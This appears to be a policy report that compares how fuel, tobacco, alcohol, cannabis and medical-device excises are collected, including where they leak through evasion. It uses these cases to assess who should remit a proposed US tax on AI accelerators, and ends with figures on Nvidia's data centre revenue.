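State taxes help to separate the two. Each state charges its own diesel tax on top of the federal one. Some have collected it from retailers, others from wholesalers or firms further upstream, and several have changed the collection point. In *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), the published version of their 2013 paper, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues used these differences to test whether it matters who remits a tax.

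Kopczuk and colleagues measured pass-through, the share of a tax that shows up in the price at the pump, and found it substantially higher when states collected the tax upstream of the retailer. The higher prices could have had another cause, such as the cost to wholesalers of financing the tax until their customers paid them, so they also looked at revenue. States received more when they collected the tax from wholesalers rather than retailers, which fits the idea that retailers had been evading the tax and passing some of the savings on to drivers.

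This is stronger evidence about the collection point than the federal reforms provide, because it compares many states and does not depend on one eventful year. But states choose when to reform, and they may tighten other rules at the same time. For example, when South Dakota moved its gasoline and diesel taxes to the terminal rack in January 1996, the same law stopped farmers from buying undyed diesel tax-free or claiming refunds of the tax on it. A rise in South Dakota's revenue could have come from either change.

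### What the terminal could not catch

Motor fuel suited this kind of tax unusually well. Nearly all of it passed through a limited number of terminals, which had to measure it anyway to bill their customers. One gallon of gasoline is much like another, so a fixed tax per gallon required no judgement about price or quality. The dye marked the fuel's tax status all the way to the engine, more reliably than any certificate or invoice could.

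The IRS detected several scams in which people claimed refunds of gasoline or diesel tax, but it did not know how common they were. Collecting the tax upstream tends to create this risk because more of the fuel has already been taxed by the time it reaches an exempt user. Dyeing untaxed diesel reduces the need for refunds. South Dakota went further by refusing refunds to farmers, so a farmer who can find only undyed fuel pays a tax meant for road users.

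Some evaders switched to products that the rules did not yet cover. Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which contained no dye, rose after the dyeing of diesel began. GAO also warned that the IRS had not dealt with the tax on products that firms added to diesel after it left the terminal. A distributor could mix 1,000 untaxed gallons into 8,000 taxed gallons and sell all 9,000 as taxed fuel. Kerosene is now a taxable fuel, and firms that blend untaxed liquids into taxed fuel must register and pay the tax on the extra volume.

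As early as 1987, the Treasury Department reported signs that daisy chains were moving up to the larger terminals and that organised crime influenced or controlled some of these terminals. A dishonest terminal operator could falsify the records that the IRS used to check everyone else. Separate reports from pipelines and barges make this harder, but they cannot prevent an operator from naming the wrong firm as the position holder.

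In 1994 the FHWA estimated that federal and state governments together were still losing nearly $3 billion a year to fuel tax evasion, according to its *Motor Fuel Tax Evasion Summary*. The same document puts the return on enforcement at $10 to $20 for every dollar spent, so collecting upstream had not removed the need for inspectors and auditors.

AI accelerators share some of the features that made fuel easy to tax. A few firms design and package nearly all of them, and the packaging line may be a bottleneck comparable to the terminal rack, although most packaging happens in Taiwan, outside the reach of American inspectors. Accelerators also last for years, so an auditor could still find one long after a fraudulent sale, whereas the fuel in a daisy chain was soon gone. But accelerators vary far more than gasoline does, and legislators would have to decide which ones to tax and whether to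 tax faster ones more. Accelerators also lack a marker as convenient as red dye. A serial number could be linked to a record of tax paid, but an inspector would need access to a private data centre and a register of chips from every maker to check it.

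## How do tobacco and alcohol taxes work through few payers, and where do they leak?

Governments tax tobacco and alcohol by controlling the places where firms make and store them. In the United States, a cigarette manufacturer owes federal tax when its cigarettes leave a licensed factory, much as fuel is taxed when it leaves a terminal. The rate is $50.33 per thousand ordinary cigarettes, or about $1.01 for a pack of 20. States collect their own cigarette taxes later in the supply chain, and smugglers profit from the differences in rates between states.

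### Inside a licensed factory

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), part of the Treasury Department, runs the federal system. *Manufacture of Tobacco Products, Cigarette Papers and Tubes, and Processed Tobacco*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a manufacturer to have a permit for each factory. TTB can refuse a permit if the premises would put tax revenue at risk or if the applicant has a tobacco-related felony conviction. If a factory occupies part of a building, solid walls must normally separate it from the rest.

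The manufacturer keeps daily records of what it makes, receives, ships, loses and destroys, and reports the totals to TTB every month. An inspector can check these records against the stock. For example, a factory that starts the month with 1 million packs, makes 10 million and ends with 2 million must account for 9 million. If it has paid tax on 7 million and can prove that it exported 1 million, it must still account for the remaining million.

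The tax becomes due when the goods leave the factory, whether or not the manufacturer has sold them. Manufacturers file returns twice a month and usually have 14 days after each period to pay. A manufacturer that defaults must pay the tax before each further shipment until TTB decides that the revenue is safe.

Each manufacturer must also post a bond large enough to cover a month's tax, but the bond for a single cigarette factory need not exceed $250,000. A factory shipping 10 million packs a month would owe about $10 million in tax for that month, or 40 times the cap. For large manufacturers, TTB therefore has to rely more on its permits, its audits and its power to demand payment in advance.

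A factory can ship cigarettes "in bond", meaning untaxed, to another licensed factory or to an export warehouse. The recipient becomes liable for the tax on receipt. Fuel wholesalers once abused a similar privilege to build daisy chains, but the tobacco rules make that harder. TTB refuses a manufacturer's permit to any firm whose main business is moving goods in bond. A manufacturer must also make at least as much tobacco as it transfers or receives in bond, which a company that exists only on paper could not do.

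The eCFR also allows untaxed removals for export if the packages carry the required marks. A manufacturer must repackage packs labelled for export before selling them domestically.

Large cigars are harder to tax than cigarettes because the tax is 52.75% of the manufacturer's price, up to about 40 cents per cigar. If a manufacturer sells to an affiliate for less than the market price, TTB can set a constructive price. If a factory makes a brand only for other companies that distribute it and set its price, the tax is based on the price those companies charge. Contract manufacturers of chips are in a similar position to that factory.

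Federal control of tobacco mostly ends when it leaves the factory. Tobacco wholesalers, distributors and retailers don't need a TTB permit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senate Finance Committee Hearing*, and TTB has only limited authority over them.

### How many firms pay

TTB's *Annual Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 132,000 authorised businesses, of which nearly 44,000 pay tax. They paid $15.4 billion that year, including $7.4 billion on tobacco and $7.2 billion on alcohol, with most of the rest on firearms and ammunition. TTB had about 500 staff.

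A small fraction of these taxpayers probably pays most of the tax. TTB's *Large Taxpayer Audits* (2019) attributes about 99% of the bureau's excise revenue to fewer than 400 of roughly 5,000 taxpayers. The same sentence was on TTB's website in 2009, and thousands of small breweries, wineries and distilleries have opened since then, so the count is out of date. But a few companies still make most American cigarettes, so revenue is probably still concentrated.

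Small producers add work but little revenue. TTB's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* says the number of taxpayers has grown by nearly 30% in five years. TTB eases the burden by letting some businesses that owe no more than $50,000 a year file quarterly.

Taxpayers that owe more than $50,000 made 99.5% of their payments on time in fiscal 2025, but filed only 90% of their production and stock reports on time. The payment rate shows that firms paid the tax they declared, but TTB needs the reports to check whether they declared enough.

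TTB collected $199 for every dollar it spent on collection, down from $375 in fiscal 2021. This ratio is a poor measure of how well the system works, because it falls when people smoke less. Tobacco revenue fell from $13.3 billion in fiscal 2016 to $7.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

Customs collects the tax on imports, so foreign goods don't escape the tax that domestic factories pay. TTB's *Tax Collections* (2026) puts total excise revenue for fiscal 2025, including imports, at $20.6 billion, which implies that customs collected about a quarter of it. Customs collected a larger share of the tax on spirits, $2.5 billion of $6.8 billion.

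Exceptions to a tax can create a lot of refund work. Since 2023, alcohol importers have had to pay the full tax at the border and then claim back from TTB any reduction a foreign producer has assigned to them. TTB received about 11,000 of these claims in fiscal 2025 and paid out $318 million. Its computer system validated 68% of eligible claims automatically. Manufacturers that used taxed spirits in products such as medicines and food flavourings claimed back another $410 million.

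### Duty suspension in the European Union

The EU uses a similar model, called duty suspension, across national borders. An authorised warehousekeeper can make, store and ship alcohol, tobacco or fuel without paying excise duty. The duty falls due when the goods leave the suspension system for sale or use, at the rate of the country where that happens.

Suppose a French distillery sends brandy to a German warehouse. Before the lorry leaves, the distillery enters the shipment in the Excise Movement and Control System, a computer network linking national authorities. The French authorities check the entry and issue a reference number, and the system sends the details to Germany. When the brandy arrives, the warehouse has five working days to report its receipt. The distillery or another approved party must guarantee the duty during the journey, and the report normally releases that guarantee.

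If no report arrives, the French authorities know which shipment to investigate and who guaranteed the duty. The German warehouse pays German duty when it releases the brandy to a shop. France collects no duty on the brandy, so it has none to refund.

The system depends on honest reports and on officials who check them. A corrupt warehouse could confirm a delivery that never arrived and let the goods go to an illegal seller. Duty suspension also doesn't prevent cross-border shopping. People who buy alcohol or tobacco in another EU country and carry it home for their own use generally pay that country's duty, so they can still save money by shopping where rates are lower.

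### State stamps and cigarette smuggling

Most American states collect their cigarette tax from distributors. A distributor buys stamps from the state, puts one on each pack and sells the packs to shops. An inspector can see from the stamp which state's tax the distributor paid, but the system works only if inspectors visit shops and the stamps are hard to forge.

Smuggling cigarettes between states is profitable because state tax rates differ widely. Tax Notes' *GAO Report Examines Tobacco Tax Evasion Schemes* reports that in 2010, state and local taxes on a case of 12,000 cigarettes were over $3,000 higher in New York City than in Richmond, Virginia, a gap of more than $5 a pack. A smuggler could buy taxed cigarettes in Richmond and sell them in New York for less than the legal price. The federal tax was about $604 a case in both cities, so it created no incentive to smuggle between them.

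Smugglers would still have this incentive if states collected their taxes upstream. Even if every manufacturer remitted New York's tax on packs bound for New York and Virginia's on packs bound for Virginia, a smuggler could still drive the cheaper Virginia packs to New York. Upstream collection would leave fewer firms able to forge stamps or hide sales, but only more equal rates would reduce the profit from moving packs between states.

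The most thorough estimate of the losses is in *Understanding the U.S. Illicit Tobacco Market* (2015), by the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine. It estimated that illicit sales made up 8.5% to 21% of the US market, or 1.24 billion to 2.91 billion packs a year, and cost state and local governments $2.95 billion to $6.92 billion a year in tax, about $2.38 per pack.

The range is wide because nobody can count illegal sales directly. The National Research Council describes three ways to estimate them from other data. The first compares tax-paid sales with what smokers say they consume. If a state's smokers report using 100 million packs and distributors paid tax on 80 million, the other 20 million must have come from somewhere else. That gap is not an exact measure of illegal sales, because some of the packs may have been bought legally in another state and smokers often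 understate how much they smoke. The second method compares recorded exports with recorded imports to find cigarettes that were labelled for export but never arrived. The third uses statistical models of demand.

In briefing slides on the report, Economics for Health (2015) recommends using several methods to estimate the size of the illegal market and warns that estimates produced with the tobacco industry's involvement are inflated. The industry has a motive to exaggerate because a large illegal market strengthens its case against higher taxes.

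The National Research Council blames evasion on corruption, weak border controls and the ease of operating illegally in some places, as well as on tax rates. It is cautious about evidence that higher taxes increase evasion. In one comparison, the share of adults who had bought from a low-tax location rose from 48.3% to 53.8% as taxes went up, but the council notes that this could be random variation.

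### Gaps between similar products

Federal tobacco taxes leak too, even though few firms remit them. In 2009 Congress raised the rate on roll-your-own tobacco from about $1.10 to $24.78 a pound, but the rate on pipe tobacco only to $2.83. GAO found that manufacturers and consumers switched to lower-taxed products. It estimated that equal rates for the two would raise at least $1.5 billion more over five years.

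The legal difference between pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco depends partly on packaging and labelling. Under TTB's rules, tobacco sold as pipe tobacco now counts as roll-your-own if the package suggests another use, for example by including cigarette papers.

Cigars create a similar problem. Small cigars, which weigh no more than three pounds per thousand, are taxed at $50.33 per thousand. If a manufacturer that sells them for $50 per thousand makes them slightly heavier, they become large cigars, and the tax at the same price falls to $26.38. The government then loses almost half the tax, even if an inspector counts every cigar correctly.

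### Serial numbers on every pack

Ordinary tax stamps show that someone paid the tax, but they don't always show where a pack has been. A serial number can link a pack to a record of its journey. The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, in force since 2018, requires member countries to put a unique, secure mark on cigarette packs. The mark must let investigators find out when and where the pack was made, its intended market and, where known, who bought it. Governments may not delegate these duties to the tobacco industry. The United States has not joined the protocol.

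The EU began tracking cigarettes in 2019. Manufacturers print a unique code on each pack, and firms record the pack's movements up to the last company before the shop. If police find packs meant for Poland in an illegal warehouse in Ireland, they can look up the last recorded owner and start investigating there.

Evidence on how well tracking works is still limited. Countries that joined the protocol at the start had until 2023 to introduce the marks for cigarettes. Kenya adopted traceable stamps in 2013 and has reported a large fall in illicit cigarettes, but its officials also checked packs in shops with scanners, so the fall could be due to the extra inspections as much as the serial numbers. Tracking does little against a factory that never registers, though inspectors can recognise its packs because they lack a valid code.

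### California moves its cannabis tax downstream

California tracks legal cannabis with a tag on every plant and product, from the farm to the shop. In 2016, voters legalised recreational cannabis and approved a 15% tax on retail sales and a tax on the weight of harvested plants. At first, distributors remitted both taxes.

This arrangement made distributors pay a tax on retail prices before the shops had sold anything, so the state estimated each retail price by adding a standard markup to the wholesale price. *How High?* (2019), a report by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, explains that with an 80% markup, the 15% retail tax became a 27% wholesale tax. A shop that bought goods for $100 paid the distributor $27 in tax, as if it would sell them for $180. That tax came to 18% of the retail price if the shop charged $150, but 10.8% if it charged $250. The markup was still in use, at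 75%, when the system ended in 2022, according to *Reminders for Cannabis Distributors and Retailers* from the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA).

The tax on harvested plants could pass through even more hands. A grower might pay it to a distributor, who passed it to a manufacturer, who passed it to a second distributor, who sent it to the state. Cahill, in Courthouse News, quotes the office's warning that cash often changed hands several times, causing security and enforcement problems.

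The Legislative Analyst's Office said that collection works best when whoever remits the tax is close to the taxed event and when taxpayers are few and visible to the public. It recommended collecting a tax on the retail price from retailers. *The 2020-21 Budget* (2020) supported the governor's plan to do this because the shop that made the taxed sale would then remit the tax, and the office gave a similar reason in a later presentation to legislators.

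According to the California Senate, the legislature suspended the tax on harvested plants in 2022 and moved the retail tax to the shops. CDTFA's *Cannabis Excise Tax Changes Beginning January 1, 2023, and New Enforcement Provisions* told distributors they would no longer need a cannabis tax account.

The change needed special rules for stock already in shops. *Section 34011.01* of the California Revenue and Taxation Code (2022) allowed a retailer that had already paid tax to a distributor to claim a credit when it sold the goods. Retailers had until April 2023 to pay distributors any tax they still owed, but the law did not oblige the tax department to enforce those debts.

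Shops now held the tax money until they filed their quarterly returns, and many did not pay in full. In early 2022 the state had more than 900 storefront dispensaries, plus delivery businesses. At the end of 2023, 15.4% of retail licensees were in default on the excise and owed $54.2 million, according to Cannabis Business Times. Including sales tax, cannabis businesses owed $243.5 million, equal to about 4% of the nearly $5.9 billion they had paid since 2018. The state can seize property, take cash from a shop's till and revoke its licence.

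Large arrears probably existed before retailers took over collection, so the new collection point probably doesn't explain all of the unpaid tax. Cannabis Law Report gives $250.4 million in unpaid sales and cannabis taxes on a 2 December, out of $4.4 billion due. The year was almost certainly 2022, because the cumulative total was so much smaller than at the end of 2023. This figure and the end-of-2023 figure use slightly different measures, so comparing them doesn't show that compliance improved.

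Another explanation is weak sales and illegal competition. In 2022 Cannabis Business Times reported a Reason Foundation estimate that illegal sellers made about two-thirds of California's cannabis sales, despite the tags on legal products. The foundation blamed the tax structure and a shortage of licensed shops, among other factors. MJBizDaily's *California cannabis sales dip below $4 billion amid tax turmoil* (2026) reports that legal sales fell from $4.4 billion in 2023 to $3.9 billion in 2025. In 2025 sales fell by about 7% while units sold fell by less than 1%, which suggests that shops were earning less per item. A shop in that position may spend the tax money on rent or wages and have nothing left when the return is due.

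The state also helped some small retailers with the transition. Shops licensed under its equity programme could keep 20% of the excise they owed from 2023 to 2025, according to mg Magazine's *California Cannabis Tax Revenue Dips in Q4 2025*.

California's experience gives little support to the idea that downstream collection is always worse. Collecting from retailers let the state tax the actual retail price instead of an estimate, but it also left the tax money with shops that were often short of cash. A distributor could have remitted a fixed tax per unit without knowing the retail price.

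### What carries over to chips

Licensing factories would work well for accelerators, because the factories that make them already keep careful stock records of these valuable goods. A tax authority could require each factory to hold a permit and compare its production, stock and shipments each month, as TTB does. But TTB licenses only factories in the United States and relies on customs for foreign cigarettes, and an American chip tax would likewise be unable to license factories in Taiwan.

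Duty suspension could let registered firms hold accelerators, sell them to each other and export them before any tax was due. That would avoid many refunds, but the tax authority would need confirmation that exported chips had arrived abroad. EU countries can get such confirmation because they share a law and a computer network, but no comparable excise network covers the chip trade.

Serial numbers would cost little relative to the price of the chips. At $1,000 per chip, the tax on one accelerator would equal the federal tax on about 1,000 packs of cigarettes. That would give smugglers, who already move chips past export controls, a strong incentive to trade in untaxed accelerators.

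TTB collects tax from thousands of small breweries and distilleries, and cigarette inspectors cannot follow packs to millions of smokers. A chip tax would involve far fewer producers and final buyers, so it would have less need for special filing rules or reduced rates for small firms, and auditors would have fewer places to look for untaxed chips.

The problem with cigars and pipe tobacco would carry over more directly. If the tax started at a set level of computing power, a designer could sell a chip just below it, much as a cigar maker can add a little weight. Licensing factories and putting serial numbers on chips would not recover the tax, because the law would not cover that chip.

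## Who is the manufacturer when the designer owns no factory?

A cigarette company usually owns its factory, its tobacco and its brand, so there is little doubt about who made the cigarettes. In the chip trade, that ownership is split among different companies. If Congress simply added AI accelerators to the list of taxable goods, the IRS and the courts would have to decide which company was the manufacturer under existing US law on manufacturers' excises.

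US manufacturers excise taxes cover goods including tyres, coal, some vaccines and fishing equipment. They apply to the first sale by the "manufacturer, producer, or importer", not to later resales. The eCFR's *Manufacturers and Retailers Excise Taxes* defines a manufacturer as anyone who produces a taxable article by processing materials or by combining two or more articles. Read literally, this definition would make the packager the manufacturer of an accelerator, because the packager joins the dies to the memory.

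Under the regulations, a customer that contracts out production counts as the manufacturer if it supplies the materials and keeps title (legal ownership) to them and to the finished article. An importer is anyone who brings a taxable article into the country. If a customs broker handles the import for the owner, the owner is the importer for excise purposes and owes the tax.

The tax becomes due when title passes to the buyer, whether or not the buyer has paid. The seller and buyer can choose in their contract when title passes. A designer that supplied a dealer on consignment, for example, would owe nothing until the dealer sold the chips. If a manufacturer leases out an article, part of the tax falls due with each lease payment.

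### Shells, cameras and fishing reels

In 1916 Congress imposed a 12.5% tax on the profits of anyone "manufacturing" artillery shells. The Carbon Steel Company had contracts to supply shells to the British government, but its own plant could make only the steel. Subcontractors did most of the remaining work, and the company argued that they were the manufacturers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Carbon Steel Company v. Lewellyn* (1920) because it had kept control of the work and owned both the materials it supplied and the finished shells. The justices also thought its argument would make the tax too easy to avoid. They ruled this way even though the subcontractors had paid the same tax on their own profits.

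On the same day, the Supreme Court held in *Worth Brothers Company v. Lederer* (1920) that a company making only rough forgings for shells also owed the tax, because the law covered "parts" of shells too. A chip statute that taxed parts of accelerators could apply to a foundry's dies in the same way.

In the case closest to that of a fabless designer, Polaroid owned the patents on its Highlander camera but hired another company, Greist, to make it. Greist bought the materials, employed the workers and worked out the production methods. Polaroid supplied only the printed matter that went in the box. Polaroid sued to recover $4.24, the 10% tax on one camera, arguing that Greist was the manufacturer and should pay tax on its own lower price.

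Polaroid lost in *Polaroid Corp. v. United States*, where the trial judge wrote that the company doing the physical labour is not always the manufacturer. Polaroid decided how many cameras Greist made and bought them all. It also bore most changes in the cost of wages and materials, and had agreed to buy the specialised tools. The judge thought it particularly significant that Greist paid no royalties for using the patents.

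On appeal, the First Circuit adopted his reasons in *Polaroid Corporation v. the United States of America* (1956) and added another. Greist could not give anyone the right to use or resell the cameras, because Polaroid already held that right through its patents. In the court's view, Greist's delivery of the cameras was therefore not a sale for tax purposes.

One of the three appeal judges dissented. He thought Greist was the manufacturer in the ordinary sense of the word, and that taxing Polaroid meant taxing a wholesaler's price, which included the wholesaler's costs and profit. The same disagreement would matter much more for accelerators, because a leading designer's price may be several times what it pays its contractors.

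Two later IRS letters show how much depends on the contract. In the first, the IRS (2014) considered a company that physically made a medical device. Its customer held an irrevocable licence to all the US intellectual property, decided how many devices the company made, and took every one that it did not export. The IRS ruled that the company making the device was not its manufacturer.

In the second letter, the IRS (2021) considered a company that designed fishing reels, owned the patents and paid for the expensive moulds. The IRS ruled that it was not the manufacturer, although it resembled Polaroid in several ways. The factory bought its own materials and bore the risk of rising costs. It could also refuse orders, and could use the patents and moulds to make other customers' reels if it paid fees and left off the designer's logo. The IRS issues such letters to individual companies, and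 nobody else can cite them as precedent.

### Applying the tests to an accelerator

If Congress taxed finished accelerators using only the standard phrase, the rule on materials and title would probably make the designer the manufacturer. The designer buys wafers from a foundry and memory from a supplier, then pays a packager to assemble them, so the packager never owns the main parts. The Polaroid decision leads to the same answer, since the designer sets the quantity and takes the whole output. The foundry makes only the wafer, which is not the taxable article.

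The answer is less certain if the packager buys the memory and substrates itself, because the designer would then own only the dies. Carbon Steel also supplied only some of the materials for its shells, but the court in that case was interpreting a wartime tax on profits and gave weight to the tax's purpose.

A designer might sell its dies to the packager and buy back the finished accelerators. Suppose the packager charged $5,000 for each accelerator and the designer resold it for $20,000. A 5% tax would be $250 if the packager were the manufacturer, but $1,000 if the designer were. The Polaroid decision suggests that the designer would still owe the tax if it kept exclusive rights to the chip. To be treated like the fishing reel company, the designer might have to let the packager sell the same chip to its competitors, which few designers would do to save $750 per accelerator.

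Scarce factory capacity also makes it less certain who the manufacturer is. A packager with more orders than it can fill decides how many accelerators each customer gets, much as the reel factory could turn down orders. But the two are only partly alike, because the packager normally can't sell one designer's chips to another.

The largest gap may be sales made abroad. If title to an accelerator passes in Taiwan to a company that builds servers in Mexico, the designer has not imported anything into the United States or sold anything there. The company that imports the finished server may also deny owing the tax, because the law taxes accelerators, not servers. Under the general rule for goods sold as a unit, the tax would apply only to the accelerator's share of the price, but a court would first have to accept that an accelerator inside a server is still a separate article.

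### When there is no ordinary price

Each company in a corporate group is a separate taxpayer under these excises, so a designer's manufacturing subsidiary could make the first sale to the group's distributor. If it charged less than the fair market price, the regulations in the eCFR would replace that price with a constructive price, as TTB can for large cigars. The same rule covers unrelated companies with "special arrangements", which might include a packager that sold accelerators back to the designer for too little.

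The regulations give a formula for the taxable price in some sales between related companies. In their example, a manufacturer sells an article to its own distributor for $10, and the distributor sells it to shops for $15. Independent distributors pay $12 for comparable articles and charge shops $16, so their margin is 25% of their selling price. Taking 25% off the related distributor's $15 gives a taxable price of $11.25. In another situation, the taxable price is 90% of the lowest price that the related distributor regularly charges independent shops.

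These formulas are designed for goods that pass from manufacturers to wholesalers to shops. Accelerators mostly go to server makers and data centres, so the IRS would usually have to use the general rule, which is based on the price manufacturers charge in the ordinary course of trade. That price would be hard to establish for an accelerator with no close equivalent.

Under the regulations, any sale to a buyer that will use or lease the article counts as a retail sale, even if the buyer orders thousands. The tax then applies to the lower of the actual price and the highest price charged to wholesalers. If a designer charged a data centre $22,000 for an accelerator and its highest wholesale price was $20,000, a 5% tax would apply to the $20,000 and come to $1,000.

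Medical device companies asked whether they could base the excise tax on their transfer prices, the prices that related companies set for income tax purposes. The Treasury Department and the IRS refused in the Federal Register's *Taxable Medical Devices* (2012) because the income tax and excise rules apply different standards. They accepted that the facts behind a transfer price might be relevant, but a transfer pricing study would not determine the price for the excise tax. A chip designer could therefore need two valuations of the same sale.

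A manufacturer can also owe tax on articles it uses itself instead of selling, as a cloud company might do with its custom chips. Under the rule set out in Tax Notes' *Tax on use by manufacturer, producer, or importer*, the tax is due when the use begins. The rule does not apply to articles used to make another taxable article, and the IRS has also exempted a manufacturer that uses one of its articles to test another.

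### Exports and further manufacture

A manufacturer can sell a taxable article free of tax for export, or to a company that will build it into another taxable article. Companies must register with the IRS to make tax-free sales. If the buyer then uses the article for something else, it takes over the manufacturer's liability. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the buyer can calculate the tax on the market price or, if it has the necessary records, on the price the original manufacturer charged.

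The exemption for further manufacture depends on whether the final product is taxable. In the 1950s, radio components were taxable when a manufacturer bought them for use in an untaxed product, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Remove Manufacturers' Excise Tax From Certain Sales* (1955) explains. The committee backed a bill to remove the tax from some of these sales, but kept it on parts such as tubes, speakers and power supplies. By the same logic, if Congress taxed accelerators but not servers, an accelerator would remain taxable when a server maker bought it. If Congress taxed both, the designer could sell the accelerator tax-free and the server maker would owe the tax on the finished server.

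### The medical device tax

The best modern test of these rules is the 2.3% excise the United States charged on medical devices from 2013 to 2015. Like accelerators, medical devices are complex and often made by contract manufacturers. Congress suspended the tax from 2016 and repealed it in December 2019, according to the IRS's *Medical Device Excise Tax*.

Congress used the standard phrase "manufacturer, producer, or importer". Before the tax began, MedCity News reported, the trade association AdvaMed sent the IRS an 18-page letter asking it to define "manufacturer". AdvaMed worried that the company making a device and the company selling it under its own brand would both have to pay.

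The final regulations kept the old rules, leaving individual companies to seek rulings or go to court. The Tax Adviser's *Update on the Medical Device Excise Tax* (2014) describes a dispute between Chemence, which manufactured a device, and Medline, which distributed it. In December 2013 a federal court in Georgia held Chemence responsible for the tax. In a separate ruling, the IRS considered a US company that had medical kits assembled abroad but kept title to the devices in them. It treated the company as the kits' producer and classed the kits as "domestically produced". A designer that owned its chips throughout packaging in Taiwan could argue for the same treatment.

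The Federal Register also shows how a definition can lead competitors to owe different taxes on the same product. A device was taxable if its manufacturer had to list it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if a customer used it for something other than medicine. One company complained that it would owe tax on all its sales because some were medical, while rivals selling the same device only for nonmedical uses would owe nothing. Chip designers could face a similar problem if the tax depended on how they marketed a chip instead of what it could do.

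The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited the tax's first two quarters. TIGTA's *The Affordable Care Act* (2014) compares the results with the IRS's estimates:

| First two quarters of 2013 | IRS estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 9,000 to 15,600 | 5,107 |
| Tax reported | $1.2 billion | $913.4 million |

The number of returns was 43% below the lowest estimate, but reported tax was only 24% below its estimate. Any companies that failed to file were therefore probably smaller than average. But the shortfall does not prove that anyone evaded the tax, because the IRS had little idea how many companies owed it. The IRS guessed that between 4,500 and 7,800 of the 16,370 businesses registered with the FDA sold taxable devices, then doubled that range to estimate the number of returns for two quarters.

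The IRS could not easily use the FDA register to find the missing companies, because the register did not record their tax identification numbers. Industry codes on income tax returns were also unreliable. Of the 2,965 businesses that filed device tax returns, 2,007 gave a code other than the one for medical equipment manufacturing. Another 5,443 businesses gave that code but filed no device tax return.

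Some of the figures companies reported were also doubtful. When TIGTA compared the tax the IRS had recorded with its own calculations, it found discrepancies totalling almost $117.8 million in 276 paper returns. The IRS told MassDevice that it had collected $1.4 billion for 2013. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had forecast $20 billion over fiscal years 2013 to 2019, an average of about $2.9 billion a year.

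A tax on a handful of chip designers would avoid most of the trouble the IRS had in finding taxpayers for the medical device tax. Taxing every "manufacturer, producer, or importer" might not avoid it, because the tax could also cover companies that import a few servers a year. A register of taxable accelerators that included each seller's tax number would give the IRS the link between products and taxpayers that it lacked for medical devices.

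### Reaching an input inside an imported product

Since 1990 the United States has taxed certain chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The tax raised solvent costs for domestic electronics factories, so Congress also taxed imported products made with those chemicals to keep manufacturers from avoiding the tax by using them abroad. CustomsMobile's *Taxes imposed with respect to ozone-depleting chemicals* shows that the regulations were still in force in early 2026.

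Tax Notes' *Imported taxable products* gives three ways to calculate what an importer owes. An importer that knows the weight of each chemical the foreign factory used can pay tax on that weight, and a signed letter from the foreign manufacturer may be enough evidence. An importer without this information uses an official table, which assigns many products a standard weight based on the most common way of making them. If the table gives no weight for the product, the tax is 1% of its declared value on entry.

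For example, the table assigns each video recorder 0.0586 pounds of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuits. In 1991 the tax was $1.37 a pound, multiplied by 0.8 to reflect the solvent's harm to the ozone layer. An importer of 100 recorders therefore owed $6.42. It owed the same even if the factory had used a different solvent, unless it could prove the exact amount.

The table also covers integrated circuits, circuit boards and computers, and its standard amounts can be crude. A computer processing unit worth up to $100,000 counts as containing 0.498 pounds of the solvent, and a more expensive one as containing 27.7 pounds. At 1991 rates, the tax rose from 55 cents to about $30 once the value passed $100,000. A similar table for servers would need to list each model and its number of accelerators.

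Importers can leave out any component or chemical on which the tax has already been paid. They can also choose to pay when the product enters the country, instead of when they first sell or use it.

A separate US tax covers imported substances, such as some plastics, whose foreign manufacturers used chemicals that are taxable in the United States. Congress revived it from July 2022. The importer owes the tax that would have applied if the manufacturer had bought those chemicals in the United States. If the importer does not provide the necessary information, the tax is 10% of the substance's appraised value, unless the IRS sets a different rate based on the usual method of production.

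A default works best when it costs more than an honest declaration. Take the earlier example of a $250,000 server containing eight accelerators, each taxed at $1,000. An importer that declared the accelerators would owe $8,000. If it claimed ignorance instead, it would owe $2,500 under a 1% default or $25,000 under a 10% default.

A tax on accelerators would be easier to check than a tax on solvents, because an accelerator stays inside the server, while a solvent may evaporate in the foreign factory.

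### Naming the remitter

A chip statute should name the remitter instead of relying on the word "manufacturer". The existing tests would probably lead to the designer in an ordinary case, but they depend on private contracts that companies can rewrite. The medical device tax also shows that regulations may leave the question unsettled even after an industry has asked for an answer. Congress could write the rule in several ways:

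- **Control of the design:** "A person who orders the production of an AI accelerator to a design that the person owns or controls shall pay the tax on its first sale or use." This would catch a fabless designer whoever bought the memory, and a cloud company that used its own chips. It could miss a foreign designer whose accelerators arrived inside another company's servers. The law would also need to treat related companies as one person, so that a designer could not escape by moving its design rights to a foreign subsidiary.
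- **Title at completion:** "The person who holds title to an AI accelerator when packaging is complete shall pay the tax when it leaves the packaging plant." This would catch the designer under the usual arrangement, but the packager if it had bought all the parts. It would give inspectors a clear event to check, but the companies could still choose the remitter by contract, and the United States would struggle to enforce the rule at plants in Taiwan.
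- **Importation:** "The importer of record shall pay the tax on each AI accelerator entering the United States, alone or inside another article. If the importer does not declare the number of accelerators, the tax is 10% of the article's value." This would catch accelerators inside foreign servers but miss those packaged and sold within the United States. The default would also be too low for cheap machines. The importer of a $60,000 used server with eight accelerators would owe $8,000 if it declared them but only $6,000 if it did not, so the law would need a minimum charge per server.

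## Should chip designers such as Nvidia pay it?

If chip designers had to remit the excise, Nvidia would pay most of it. Its data centre computing revenue was $162.4 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. A 10% tax on that revenue would have raised $16.2 billion if sales had stayed the same. That is more than the $15.4 billion the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau collected from nearly 44,000 alcohol, tobacco and firearms taxpayers in fiscal 2025. The $16.2 billion is a rough upper limit, because the revenue includes foreign sales and some equipment other than accelerators.

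Nvidia has grown quickly since fiscal 2026. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres, which was more than half its data centre revenue for all of fiscal 2026.

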